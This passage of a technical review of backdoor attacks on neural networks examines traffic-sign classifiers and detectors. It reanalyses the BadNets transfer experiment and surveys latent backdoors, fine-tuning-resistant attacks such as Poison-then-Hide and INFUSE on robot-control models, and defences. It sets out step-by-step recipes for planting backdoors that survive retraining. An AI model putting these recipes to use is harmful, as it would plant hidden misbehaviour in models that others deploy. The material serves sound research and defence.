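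How to describe the outcome depends on which network was retrained. If it was the random-target network, the attacker had aimed for untargeted error from the start, and some of that error survived retraining. If it was the stop-to-speed-limit network, the backdoor lost its target during retraining. Neither case provides evidence that a targeted backdoor kept its target.

### Amplifying the neurons that respond to the sticker

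Gu and colleagues checked that the neurons which respond to the sticker in the American network also respond to it on Swedish signs. Since the convolutional layers were frozen, this mainly confirms that a sticker in a Swedish street scene is similar enough to one in an American scene to activate the same neurons. The sticker seems to activate them less on Swedish signs, which may partly explain why the effect was so much weaker. The colour scale for the difference between stickered and clean signs reaches about 40 in the American plot and about 15 in the Swedish one.

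The researchers then tried to strengthen it. Before uploading the American network, an attacker can multiply the input weights and biases of the sticker-responsive neurons by a factor $k$. These neurons apply the function $\max(0, z)$, so for any positive $k$

$$\max\big(0,\; k(wa + b)\big) = k\,\max(0,\; wa + b).$$

Active neurons become $k$ times as active, while silent ones stay silent. For each value of $k$, the researchers made a new version of the American network and adapted it to Swedish signs as before. The first two columns of figures are the published accuracies in per cent, and the rest are differences in percentage points.

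| $k$ | Clean signs | Stickered signs | Gap between the two | Below the honest network on stickered signs (70.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

Amplification clearly strengthens the backdoor. At $k = 20$ the network labelled fewer than half of the stickered signs correctly, and the gap in accuracy between clean and stickered signs had grown from 13.3 points at $k = 1$ to 23.2. Beyond $k = 50$ the gap stays at about 28 points while both accuracies keep falling, so further amplification mostly makes the network worse on all signs. Between $k = 1$ and $k = 100$, accuracy fell by 30.8 points on stickered signs and 15.5 on clean signs, so about half of the attacker's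 apparent gain is general damage to the network.

The table's seven rows also partly make up for the missing repeats, because each is a separate retraining of the fully connected layers. The sticker lowered accuracy by at least 13 points in all seven. The figures also change smoothly from row to row, which would be surprising if retraining added much noise to the averages. But all seven networks were retrained from the same American network, and the researchers report only one honest control.

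The fall in clean accuracy from 74.9 to 59.4 per cent shows that at least some of the amplified neurons also respond to ordinary Swedish street scenes. Gu and colleagues describe these neurons as active only when the sticker is present. If that were strictly true, multiplying their output would change nothing on clean images. The frozen layers would compute the same features for every $k$, and retraining would give roughly the same clean accuracy. Many Swedish signs have a yellow background, which might be enough to activate a neuron trained on yellow squares.

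This reasoning is exact only for the procedure in the journal version. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues describe multiplying the input weights but do not mention the biases, although both versions report identical results. If $b$ was left unchanged, a large enough $k$ could activate a neuron that a negative bias had kept inactive, and amplification would then have created part of the response to clean signs.

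The researchers did not amplify comparable groups of neurons in the honest network, so it is unclear how much of the damage on stickered signs would come from any amplification. They also don't report the amplified networks' accuracy on *American* signs. The uploaded network has to do well on those signs, and its fully connected layers were trained on the features before amplification. An attacker could probably retrain those layers to compensate, but the researchers haven't shown that a network with $k = 20$ would pass a check on American signs.

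### Where the 25 per cent comes from

The best-known result of the Swedish experiment is a 25 per cent drop in accuracy, which appears in the abstracts of the preprint, the workshop paper and the journal version. None of these abstracts mentions amplification, and the figure does not match the results obtained without it. The unamplified backdoor lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, which is 17.8 per cent of the clean accuracy and 10.8 points more than the drop in the honestly trained network.

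In the body of the journal version, the number appears in the discussion of amplification. There Gu and colleagues write that at $k = 20$ a 3 per cent drop on clean images buys a drop of more than 25 per cent on stickered ones. The same sentence in the preprint has a slip, "k=25%", where the journal version has "> 25%". They do not say what they are comparing with, and the base makes a difference:

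| Possible comparison at $k = 20$ | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stickered signs, against the same network's clean accuracy (68.3) | 23.2 |
| Stickered signs, against the honest network on stickered signs (70.2) | 25.1 |
| Stickered signs, against the unamplified network's clean accuracy (74.9) | 29.8 |
| Clean signs, against the honest network (72.7) | 4.4 |
| Clean signs, against the unamplified network (74.9) | 6.6 |

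Compared with the honest network, the $k = 20$ network's drop in accuracy on stickered signs fits "more than 25 per cent", but its drop on clean signs is 4.4 points rather than 3. The row for $k = 10$ arguably fits better. Measured from the unamplified network's clean accuracy of 74.9 per cent, accuracy there drops by 3.6 points on clean signs and 25.2 on stickered signs. The researchers may have described the $k = 10$ network and written $k = 20$ by mistake, though this is a guess. In either case, the figure is for an amplified backdoor.

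The journal version adds to the confusion in two places. Its introduction attributes the 25 per cent drop to the plain backdoored network, then says amplification can increase the effect *further*. Its abstract reports a 25 per cent drop "on average for the new task" without saying that the sticker must be present. Read literally, this means the adapted network was bad at recognising Swedish signs in general, when it was slightly better than the clean one.

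### How the result gets retold

The abstracts also make it easy to misunderstand what survived. In the preprint's abstract, Gu and colleagues describe a network that labels stickered stop signs as speed limits, then report in the next clause that "the backdoor in our US street sign detector can persist" after retraining. Someone who reads only the abstract will naturally take "the backdoor" to mean the switch from stop to speed limit.

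People who worked through the results have described them more carefully. The blogger dnl0x00, summarising the preprint in December 2017, called the Swedish result "a successful untargeted attack" and quoted the plain accuracies rather than the 25 per cent, but misquoted 61.6 as 61.1. Liu and colleagues, a team of three, two of whom had written the original paper, also call the random-target attack untargeted in their replication of it on American signs.

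Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, use a narrower idea of a backdoor. They describe BadNets as a method in which the attacker picks a target label and relabels the poisoned images to match, and they argue that transfer learning will "completely" disrupt rules inserted this way. The Swedish experiment does not contradict that claim for rules that make the network output one chosen label. But "completely" is too strong if it covers any effect of the trigger, because the sticker still caused about 11 points of extra loss.

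The Swedish experiment also covers only one way of adapting a network. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed during retraining, so their figures do not apply to a user who fine-tunes the whole network on Swedish signs. The experiment is hard to extend from their published material, because the notes to their code give steps and results only for the American attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) provides a partial comparison. The researchers put a BadNets backdoor into a classifier for German signs and fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor faded slowly as fine-tuning went on.

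## When does a backdoor survive transfer learning?

On Swedish signs, the sticker still caused errors, but the attacker no longer controlled which ones. The way training adjusts weights explains both outcomes. It also helps predict what happens when a user retrains more of the network or an attacker prepares the network for retraining.

### Why the sticker still causes errors

Suppose the user retrains a single layer, which computes a score for each class $c$:

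$$s_c = \sum_j v_{cj}\,h_j + b_c$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the frozen layers, $v_{cj}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. With the usual error measure for classifiers, one image contributes

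$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{cj}} = (p_c - y_c)\,h_j,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

If neuron $j$ responds only to the sticker, $h_j$ is zero on every clean image, and so is the gradient for the weights $v_{cj}$ leading out of the neuron. Those weights therefore keep the values they had when retraining began. Liu and colleagues note that fine-tuning in general updates only the weights of neurons that at least one input activates. In the Swedish network the starting values were random, because Gu and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. A sticker therefore adds an arbitrary amount, $v_{cj}h_j$, to the score of each class $c$.

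An invented example shows the effect on a mandatory sign when the sticker neuron has an activation of 5:

| | Information | Mandatory | Prohibitory | Warning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without the sticker | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights from the sticker neuron | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Amount the sticker adds | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Scores with the sticker | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

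The network now labels the mandatory sign "information". An information sign that starts with 2.0 for "information" and 1.0 for "mandatory" ends with 3.5 and 0.0, so it keeps its correct label. In general, a sign of class $t$ loses to class $c$ when

$$h_j\,(v_{cj} - v_{tj}) > s_t - s_c,$$

with both scores taken without the sticker. The mandatory sign led by 1.0, and the sticker shifted the balance by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Had the activation been below 2, the label would not have changed. This is also why amplifying the neurons made errors on Swedish signs more common.

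The example is only an explanation, and it is simpler than the real network. Gu and colleagues retrained three layers rather than one, and they found groups of neurons that responded to the sticker. Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step even when the gradient is zero. The neurons were also somewhat active on clean images, since amplifying them lowered clean accuracy, so retraining must have adjusted at least some of their outgoing weights.

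In the example, a single neuron always pushes predictions towards information signs, so that class should never lose accuracy, but all five Swedish classes did. This may be because stickers of different sizes activate several neurons in different proportions, and the later layers treat those combinations as evidence for different labels.

### Why the attacker loses the chosen label

Yao and colleagues argue that transfer learning replaces the output label an ordinary backdoor depends on. The attacker also can't poison the public model with a label that will exist only in the user's later application. In their view, the attacker has only a short window to insert such a backdoor, after the user adapts the model and before the user deploys it.

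In the formula above, the rule "a sticker means speed limit" requires a large weight from the sticker neurons to the "speed limit" score. The Swedish user discarded that weight but kept the neurons, so the sticker could still cause errors even though the attacker's rule was gone.

The objection depends on the user having new labels. Someone who downloads the American detector and retrains it on more American signs, using the same three classes, can start from the attacker's output weights. If the sticker neurons don't activate on the new images, the gradient is zero, so retraining preserves both the neurons and the attacker's rule, including its target.

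### Tying the sticker to a class the user will add

Yao and colleagues designed an attack that keeps its target even when the labels change. They call it a latent backdoor, because it stays inactive until the user adds the class that the attacker has in mind. The attacker

1. picks a target class that users are likely to add, such as the American stop sign, and collects a few images of it along with images of other signs,
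2. temporarily retrains the public model to recognise the target class,
3. computes a sticker pattern that gives any image nearly the same activations at some internal layer, $K_t$, as a clean image of the target class,
4. adjusts the model's weights to make that match closer still, and
5. puts the original output layer back and releases the model, with advice to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers.

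For the fourth step, the attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K_t}(x_{\mathrm{sticker}}),\, \phi\big).$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error on the clean image $x$ with true label $y$. The second term compares $F_\theta^{K_t}(x_{\mathrm{sticker}})$, the activations at layer $K_t$ for the same image with the sticker, with $\phi$, representative activations for the target class. The function $D$ measures their mean squared difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

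The user then trains new final layers, which learn to label stop-sign features "stop". Since the sticker produces nearly the same features, the new layers label a stickered speed-limit sign "stop" as well. The attacker doesn't need to know the new layers' weights, because any final layers that recognise stop signs reliably should also respond to the sticker, provided the user keeps the first $K_t$ layers unchanged.

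Unlike the silent neuron, the features used by a latent backdoor respond to clean stop signs, so the gradient on their outgoing weights is not zero. The user's own training on clean images then connects those features to the attacker's label. The released model has no output for the target class, so nobody can find the backdoor by checking the model's labels one by one.

### From German signs to American ones

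For their traffic-sign test, Yao and colleagues used a classifier with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the 43 classes of German signs in GTSRB. Acting as the user, they froze the first six layers and retrained the last two on about 3,650 American signs from LISA, sorted into 17 classes. They picked the target class at random from these and gave the attacker 50 images of it. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4 per cent of the image.

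In the test with dataset images, the model transferred from a source model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 84.7 per cent on clean images. The researchers then repeated the attack using their own smartphone photographs of an American stop sign instead of the dataset images.

| Images from which the attacker learned the target | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 images from the dataset | 100 | 85.6 |
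| One image from the dataset, average of 20 runs | 70.1 | 83.6 |
| Several smartphone photographs | 100 | 88.8 |
| One smartphone photograph, average | 67.1 | 87.4 |

In the dataset attack, the adapted network assigned all 340 German test signs with the trigger to the chosen American class. Yao and colleagues say the success rate was the same on American test signs with the trigger, but they omit the figures. So a targeted backdoor can survive transfer learning intact, and a user who compared clean accuracies would see nothing wrong.

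The smartphone test matters because an attacker may not have access to the user's dataset or even know which one the user will choose. The model learned what a stop sign looks like from the smartphone photographs, but the paper describes no test with a printed trigger on a real sign. It also gives the number of photographs first as 10 and then as 16.

In the smartphone test, the sticker turned *other* signs into stop signs, the opposite of the switch in *BadNets*. Yao and colleagues warn that a car could brake abruptly in front of a stickered speed-limit sign. To make a car run a stop sign, the attacker would have to choose "speed limit" as the target class. Nothing in the method rules that out, and the target in the dataset test was chosen at random, which suggests that "stop" isn't a special case. But the researchers report no result for turning stop signs into speed-limit signs.

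The attacker also can't use just any sticker. When Yao and colleagues replaced the computed pattern with 100 random ones, the success rate stayed below 20 per cent. In *BadNets*, by contrast, all three ordinary stickers worked on American signs. A latent trigger has to produce features in the network similar to those of the target class, which a Post-it note is unlikely to do by chance.

The experiment also uses cropped signs and a trigger in a fixed corner of the image, so its 100 per cent success rate isn't directly comparable with the figures for the Swedish detector.

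### What happens if the user trains an earlier layer

In Yao and colleagues' traffic-sign network, the earliest layer where the backdoor worked well was the sixth, which is the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers have many more activations to match, and the optimisation often failed to converge there. The user in the traffic-sign test froze exactly six layers, so a user who ignored the advice and trained more layers would have changed some that the backdoor relied on.

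The researchers tested four defences on a 16-layer face-recognition network with the backdoor in layer 14. Two existing backdoor defences and blurring the input images either failed or reduced accuracy too much. The fourth defence, tuning more layers, cut the attack success rate to 0 per cent once the user trained any layer before the fourteenth.

A plausible reason is that changing an early layer changes the features of both clean and stickered images. Training on clean images then teaches the later layers to recognise the target class by its new features. The attacker had matched the features of stickered images at layer 14 to those of the target class, but without stickered images in the training data to maintain that match, the two sets of features diverge.

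Tuning more layers as a defence lowered clean accuracy when the training data stayed the same, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. People use transfer learning because they have little data, and a small dataset may not be enough to retrain a large network. The user also doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safe option is to train every layer, which is likely to reduce accuracy the most.

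### Training every layer on the same task

If the user freezes nothing, a neuron that computes $\max(0, z)$ and is silent on every clean image would still keep both its incoming and its outgoing weights, because the incoming weights also have a zero gradient whenever $z$ is negative. But the layers below the neuron are being trained too, so its inputs can change, and the silent-neuron argument does not guarantee that the backdoor survives.

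Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning under conditions that should favour the attacker. They trained classifiers on a poisoned set of images, then fine-tuned them on a clean set one fifth the size. The labels stayed the same, and they mention no frozen layers. One dataset contained photographs of five kinds of flower, and the other (CIFAR-10) contained tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. After setting some images aside for validation, they had about 640 clean flower photographs or 7,600 clean CIFAR-10 images for fine-tuning.

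These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for a black square in a fixed position:

| Network | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 8 | 74 | 4 |
| NasNet | 65 | 18 | 74 | 9 |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 5 | 67 | 5 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in every case and barely affected clean accuracy. The remaining attack success rate was often close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. A flower classifier that is 89 per cent accurate assigns, on average, about 3 per cent of images to any particular wrong class, so a success rate of 5 per cent barely counts as an attack. The 18 per cent that NasNet retained clearly exceeds that level.

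Given these results, the backdoor probably depended partly on neurons that clean images also activate. If it had consisted entirely of silent neurons, the attacker's rule should have survived largely intact, since the user kept the attacker's labels. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They tested an attacker who deliberately puts the backdoor into neurons that the clean task uses, and found that ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well against it as their own, more elaborate defence, because clean images now caused updates to the relevant weights.

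Fine-tuning doesn't always remove a backdoor. The first factor in the gradient $(p_c - y_c)h_j$ can also be close to zero, because the backdoored model already fits the clean images well. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests this as a reason why fine-tuning fails against some stronger attacks, since training then makes only minor changes to the model's weights. One of the attacks it names, Blended, mixes a pattern into the image instead of pasting on a patch. Truong and colleagues similarly found that patterns laid over the whole image could survive clean retraining if they were opaque enough, although people would then notice them easily.

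This second factor should matter less when the user moves to a new task. A network with a new output layer makes many mistakes at first, so $p_c - y_c$ is large and the weights change more. Full fine-tuning on new labels should therefore weaken a backdoor more than either the Swedish procedure or further training on the same task would.

### Training every layer on a new task

Recent work on pretrained vision models largely supports this, with an important exception. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image encoders, the part of a model that turns an image into features. They then fine-tuned every layer on a clean dataset from a different task. In their main comparison, they adapted models pretrained on ordinary photographs to RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite images with 45 classes and 18,944 training images. The backdoor's target label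 was "parking lot".

They compared their own attack with four earlier ones. Latent is the method of Yao and colleagues. NeuBA ties the trigger to chosen internal activations, FAB trains the backdoor against simulated fine-tuning, and Hibernated makes the updates for the clean task also serve the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after the clean fine-tuning, for two encoders:

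| Attack | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | CLIP, before | CLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| NeuBA | 97.8 | 7.5 | 98.1 | 9.3 |
| FAB | 97.3 | 22.4 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| Hibernated | 7.0 | 12.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.0 | 87.1 | 6.1 | 60.4 |

The low figures overstate the backdoor's effect, because Jin and colleagues count every triggered image that gets the target label, including those that really show a parking lot. With 45 classes of about equal size, a network with no backdoor would score about 2 per cent. The latent backdoor worked every time on American signs with six layers frozen, but had no detectable effect when the user trained all the layers.

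NeuBA is the closest comparison to the Swedish result because it is untargeted, and its success rate is the share of triggered images that the network mislabels. After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 network mislabelled 7.5 per cent of triggered images and 7.4 per cent of clean ones. The attack therefore caused almost no extra errors, even though it was designed to survive transfer learning. If the Swedish user had also trained the convolutional layers, the 11 points of excess loss might have disappeared too, but NeuBA's result is weak evidence for this because the trigger, network and task were different.

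There is little other evidence on this point. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, notes that targeted attacks are by far the most studied kind. A study that counts only mistakes that produce the attacker's chosen label will report that a backdoor is gone even if the trigger still causes other mistakes, as it did with the Swedish backdoor.

The comparison is also limited because Latent and NeuBA rely on layers that stay frozen, and Jin and colleagues tested them outside the conditions they were designed for. The older methods did not fail in every test, either. When the researchers moved a smaller network from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FAB reached 52.3 per cent after full fine-tuning and Hibernated reached 53.8, close to the new attack's 54.1. A network without a backdoor would score about 10 per cent on these ten digits, so all three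 backdoors partly survived.

### How a backdoor can outlast full fine-tuning

The attack by Jin and colleagues has three stages. First, the attacker collects data similar to what the user will have, fine-tunes a set of practice models on it (ten by default), and computes a trigger that works on all of them, in the hope that it will also work on the user's model. Second, the attacker trains the encoder on clean and triggered images together, so that it learns both the user's future task and the backdoor. Third, the attacker trains the encoder not to respond to the trigger, which hides the backdoor until the user's fine-tuning brings it back.

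Two parts of this recipe seem to matter most. The first is the computed trigger. When Jin and colleagues used a sine-wave pattern, random noise or the trigger from the latent attack instead, the backdoor could work well after poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased it. Yao and colleagues found something similar with random patterns. These results suggest that a backdoor triggered by an ordinary yellow square is also less likely to survive fine-tuning.

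The second factor is learning the clean task alongside the backdoor. Encoders that had learned the clean task better before release tended to have higher backdoor success rates after fine-tuning, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. Jin and colleagues think the backdoor then shares features with the clean task, which makes the backdoor harder to overwrite.

This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, who attribute fine-tuning's success against backdoors to shared neurons, but both can be right. Sharing exposes the backdoor's weights to updates, and the direction of those updates determines whether they destroy it. If the user's task needs the same features, training will tend to preserve them. The Hibernated attack shows that sharing alone doesn't ensure a backdoor survives. Its ResNet-50 encoder reached 68 per cent accuracy on the aerial images before release, but the attack's success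 rate after fine-tuning was only 12.3 per cent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain how fine-tuning reactivates their backdoor.

The trigger in *Poison-then-Hide* covers the entire image and changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An attacker can add such a pattern to a digital file but can't stick it on a stop sign. The paper therefore shows that full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee safety, but not that a sticker backdoor would survive it.

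### Which clean data remove the backdoor

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on far more clean data than the attacker had. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on the house numbers, the user always fine-tuned on the full collection of about 600,000 images, while the attacker had between 3,000 and 73,000. The backdoor's success rate stayed between 51.8 and 58.4 per cent, even when the user had 200 times as much data as the attacker. Because they varied only the amount of data the attacker had, the experiment can't show how the result depends on the size of the user's dataset.

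Set beside the few hundred flower photographs that nearly eliminated a black-square backdoor, this suggests that the number of clean images matters less than how the attacker built the backdoor. The content of the images matters too. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled copies of some of the 919 images that the attacker had poisoned:

| Share of the poisoned images the user also had | Attack success rate (%) |
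|---|---|
| None | 99.7 |
| 25 per cent | 46.7 |
| 50 per cent | 49.7 |
| 75 per cent | 7.2 |
| All | 0.0 |

The middle rows have margins of error of nearly 50 points either way, but the first and last rows are clear. Correct labels on the same pictures contradict what the attacker taught the network. This could help a user who retrains on a public dataset that the attacker also used. It would not have helped the Swedish user, whose images did not overlap with the American ones.

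A large difference between the attacker's images and the user's can also defeat the attack. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor for photographed house numbers and then fine-tuned the encoder on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have the same ten labels. To exclude ordinary mistakes and images that already belonged to the target class, they counted only images that the trigger switched to the target label. The rate of such switches was 45.2 per cent when the user trained and tested on house numbers, but 0.04 per cent with handwritten digits. Most of the drop occurred without any new training, since the rate was already down to 1.1 per cent when the researchers tested the network trained on house numbers on handwritten digits.

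The backdoor survived better when the attacker's and user's datasets were more alike. With a ResNet-50 encoder, an attacker who had prepared on RESISC still switched 87.5 per cent of eligible images after the user fine-tuned on a different collection of aerial photographs, which also had a "parking lot" class. American and Swedish road signs probably differ less than photographed and handwritten digits do, but no one has measured this.

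The data also matter in distillation, where a new network learns to reproduce an existing network's outputs instead of copying its weights. A backdoor made of silent neurons should not pass to the new network if the user distils on clean images, because the old network's outputs on those images would not reveal it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that can survive distillation on clean images. The attacker relabels ordinary training images that already satisfy a chosen rule, without adding any pattern to them. Clean images that fit the rule then carry the backdoor into the new network. In a test on 50 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the target class from the images used for distillation.

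### Layers that training barely changes

How far a layer's weights move may matter more than whether the user freezes the layer. LoRA, a popular way to adapt large models, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In a single run on the house numbers, Jin and colleagues used LoRA to train only 2.5 per cent of the parameters, and their attack succeeded 55.0 per cent of the time, about as often as after full fine-tuning. One run can't establish a general rule, and this attack already survives full fine-tuning. But a user who adapts a model with LoRA still keeps the attacker's original weights, much as the Swedish user did.

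Some layers hardly change even when the user fine-tunes the whole model, and an attacker can look for them in advance. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Its attack, INFUSE, first measures which modules fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged, then trains the backdoor into those modules alone. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3 and 91.7 per cent of the time on two simulated benchmarks and 79.8 per cent on real robot tasks. The corresponding rates for an earlier attack, BadVLA, were 31.7, 39.4 and 36.6 per cent. The backdoored models completed 95.0 per cent of clean tasks, compared with 96.4 per cent for standard models.

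## Has the attack been reproduced on other sign datasets and detectors?

An exact repeat of the American experiment would need a detector, street scenes with American signs, and a sticker that makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The closest known repeats are by the original team and a collaborator. Gu and colleagues reran the attack for their published code, and Liu and colleagues rebuilt the untargeted version, with a success rate of 99.2 per cent. Other researchers have mostly used the same method of pasting a patch onto training images, changing the labels and training as usual, but with different signs or models. Their results are good evidence that the method works in general, but not a check on the original figures.

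### Other sign datasets

Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer (2019), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, evaluated poisoning attacks on several traffic-sign datasets. Most other studies train classifiers on one dataset of cropped signs, usually the German GTSRB. The trigger varies much less in size in these cropped images than it would on a real road.

These reproductions often come from work on defences, because researchers need backdoored networks to test them on. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on finding and removing backdoors, includes reproduced attacks on traffic-sign recognition as well as attacks on digit and face recognition. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri (2020) tested a detection method on thousands of networks trained on four datasets, including GTSRB. The scale of that test suggests that backdoors in image classifiers are not difficult to produce.

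*Federated machine learning* (Nuding, 2020), a TU Wien thesis, found that traffic-sign classifiers are also vulnerable to backdoors when several parties train one model together without pooling their data. *Backdoor defenses* (Milakovic, 2021), another TU Wien thesis, used the German signs and found that the choice of trigger had a big effect on whether the attack succeeded. In the American experiment, by contrast, the results for the square, the bomb and the flower were within four percentage points of each other. The German-to-American attack by Yao and colleagues also used cropped signs.

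### What makes the attack succeed

In their road-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues varied the picture on the sticker but not its relative size, its place on the sign or, as far as they report, the share of poisoned images. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) systematically varied the trigger's size, position and colour, and the share of poisoned images. They report training 11,120 backdoored classifiers, with five runs for each setting. They used handwritten digits, small CIFAR-10 pictures and TinyImageNet photographs in 200 classes, so some of the findings may not apply to road signs.

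The experiment used clean pretrained networks, with most layers frozen and the rest retrained on partly poisoned data. It therefore measures how easily an attacker can insert a backdoor during transfer learning, not whether an existing backdoor survives it.

Trigger size mattered more than the share of poisoned images. The triggers were squares with sides of 4, 6 or 8 per cent of the image's width and height, so the largest covered 0.64 per cent of the area. In one setting, with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, enlarging the square from 6 to 8 per cent raised the attack success rate on a ResNet classifier from 40 to more than 90 per cent. On the digits, the success rate on AlexNet, an older network, stayed at about 10 per cent with the two smaller squares, which is no better than chance with ten classes, but reached as much as 80 per cent with the largest. A thesis from Delft University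 of Technology, also titled *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, reports that larger triggers had higher success rates in almost all cases, and that the effect of position depended on the network.

Abad and colleagues found no position for the square that was best on every dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, small squares worked worse in the middle than in the corners. On TinyImageNet the attack mostly failed unless the square was in the middle. Colour mattered largely through contrast. For example, a black square in the black corner of a digit image gives the network almost nothing to learn. In the untargeted American attack, the network labelled only 1.9 per cent of stickered warning signs correctly, so any weakening from putting a yellow square on a yellow sign was small there.

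The American experiment left open whether an attacker could succeed by slipping a few pictures into someone else's dataset. Abad and colleagues poisoned between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the training images, and with a large enough trigger this was often sufficient. Higher shares usually made the attack more successful but also lowered clean accuracy, by less than one point in almost every case and by about two points in the worst. For classifiers, the attacker does not need anything like the half of all stop-sign pictures that Gu and colleagues appear to have poisoned.

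The attack's success also depends on the network. VGG, the network with the most neurons in the study, was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. Truong and colleagues saw similar differences between their flower classifiers. When Abad and colleagues froze AlexNet's feature layers and all but the last of its fully connected ones, the success rate was close to zero, but it rose when they let all the fully connected layers train. They suspect, but aren't certain, that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, contribute to its resistance. Freezing layers thus seems to preserve a backdoor that is already in them, as in the Swedish network, but to make it harder to insert a new one through poisoned data.

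Newer work on detectors suggests that the variety of the training images matters as much as the trigger. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied DETR, a transformer-based detector that relates every part of an image to every other part. They trained it to label all objects "person" when a small patch was in the top left corner of the image. When they moved the patch across the image in steps of 50 pixels, the average success rate over 144 positions was only about 4 per cent. A patch that was 50 pixels wide in training worked up to 87 per cent of the time at that size, but noticeably less often when they shrank or enlarged it.

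Their remedy was to train on pictures of a real object, a mug, at many sizes, positions and viewing angles. Gu and colleagues had done part of this in 2017 when they scaled each sticker to its sign. That is probably one reason their attack worked on street scenes.

### When has an attack on a detector succeeded?

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, distinguishes three kinds of failure. The detector can mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there.

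Researchers count a predicted box as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The usual minimum is 0.5, which is the overlap between two identical boxes when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

The standard summary of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for a single class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Some researchers also average over stricter requirements for the overlap between reported and true boxes, up to 0.95. This gives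 lower figures, so mAP values from different papers may not be comparable.

Turning "stop" into "speed limit" is an attack that misnames an object, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, point out that it has two parts. Let $F(x \oplus t)$ be the detector's list of boxes and labels for an image $x$ with the trigger $t$ added, $o$ the location of the sign, $y$ its true label and $y_t$ the attacker's label. A complete attack requires both

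$$(o, y) \notin F(x \oplus t) \quad\text{and}\quad (o, y_t) \in F(x \oplus t).$$

The attack succeeds only if the detector replaces the true label with the false one. An experimenter who checks only for the false label will count an attack as successful even if the detector reports both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in the same spot.

### The first general study of detectors

Chan, Dong and colleagues set out the attacks that most later studies use in *BadDet* (2022). They used everyday photographs rather than road signs, from the datasets PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80 classes). They attacked Faster R-CNN, as Gu and colleagues had, and YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern, and the target class was "person".

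The easiest attack made the detectors report objects that weren't there. With 10 per cent of the VOC training images poisoned, both detectors reported a person at the trigger about 98 per cent of the time. Making them misname an object was harder. Even with 30 per cent of the images poisoned, it worked 88.2 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN and 75.7 per cent on YOLOv3. Making them miss people worked 67.3 and 55.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Chan and colleagues suggest that a network learns to recognise a trigger more easily than to use it to cancel another object's features.

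They also placed the trigger at random inside each object's box in both training and testing, and Faster R-CNN misclassified 88.3 per cent of the objects, almost as many as before. This fits the DETR results. The trigger's position seems to matter little if the training images cover the positions that occur later, but a great deal otherwise.

### Road signs in newer detectors

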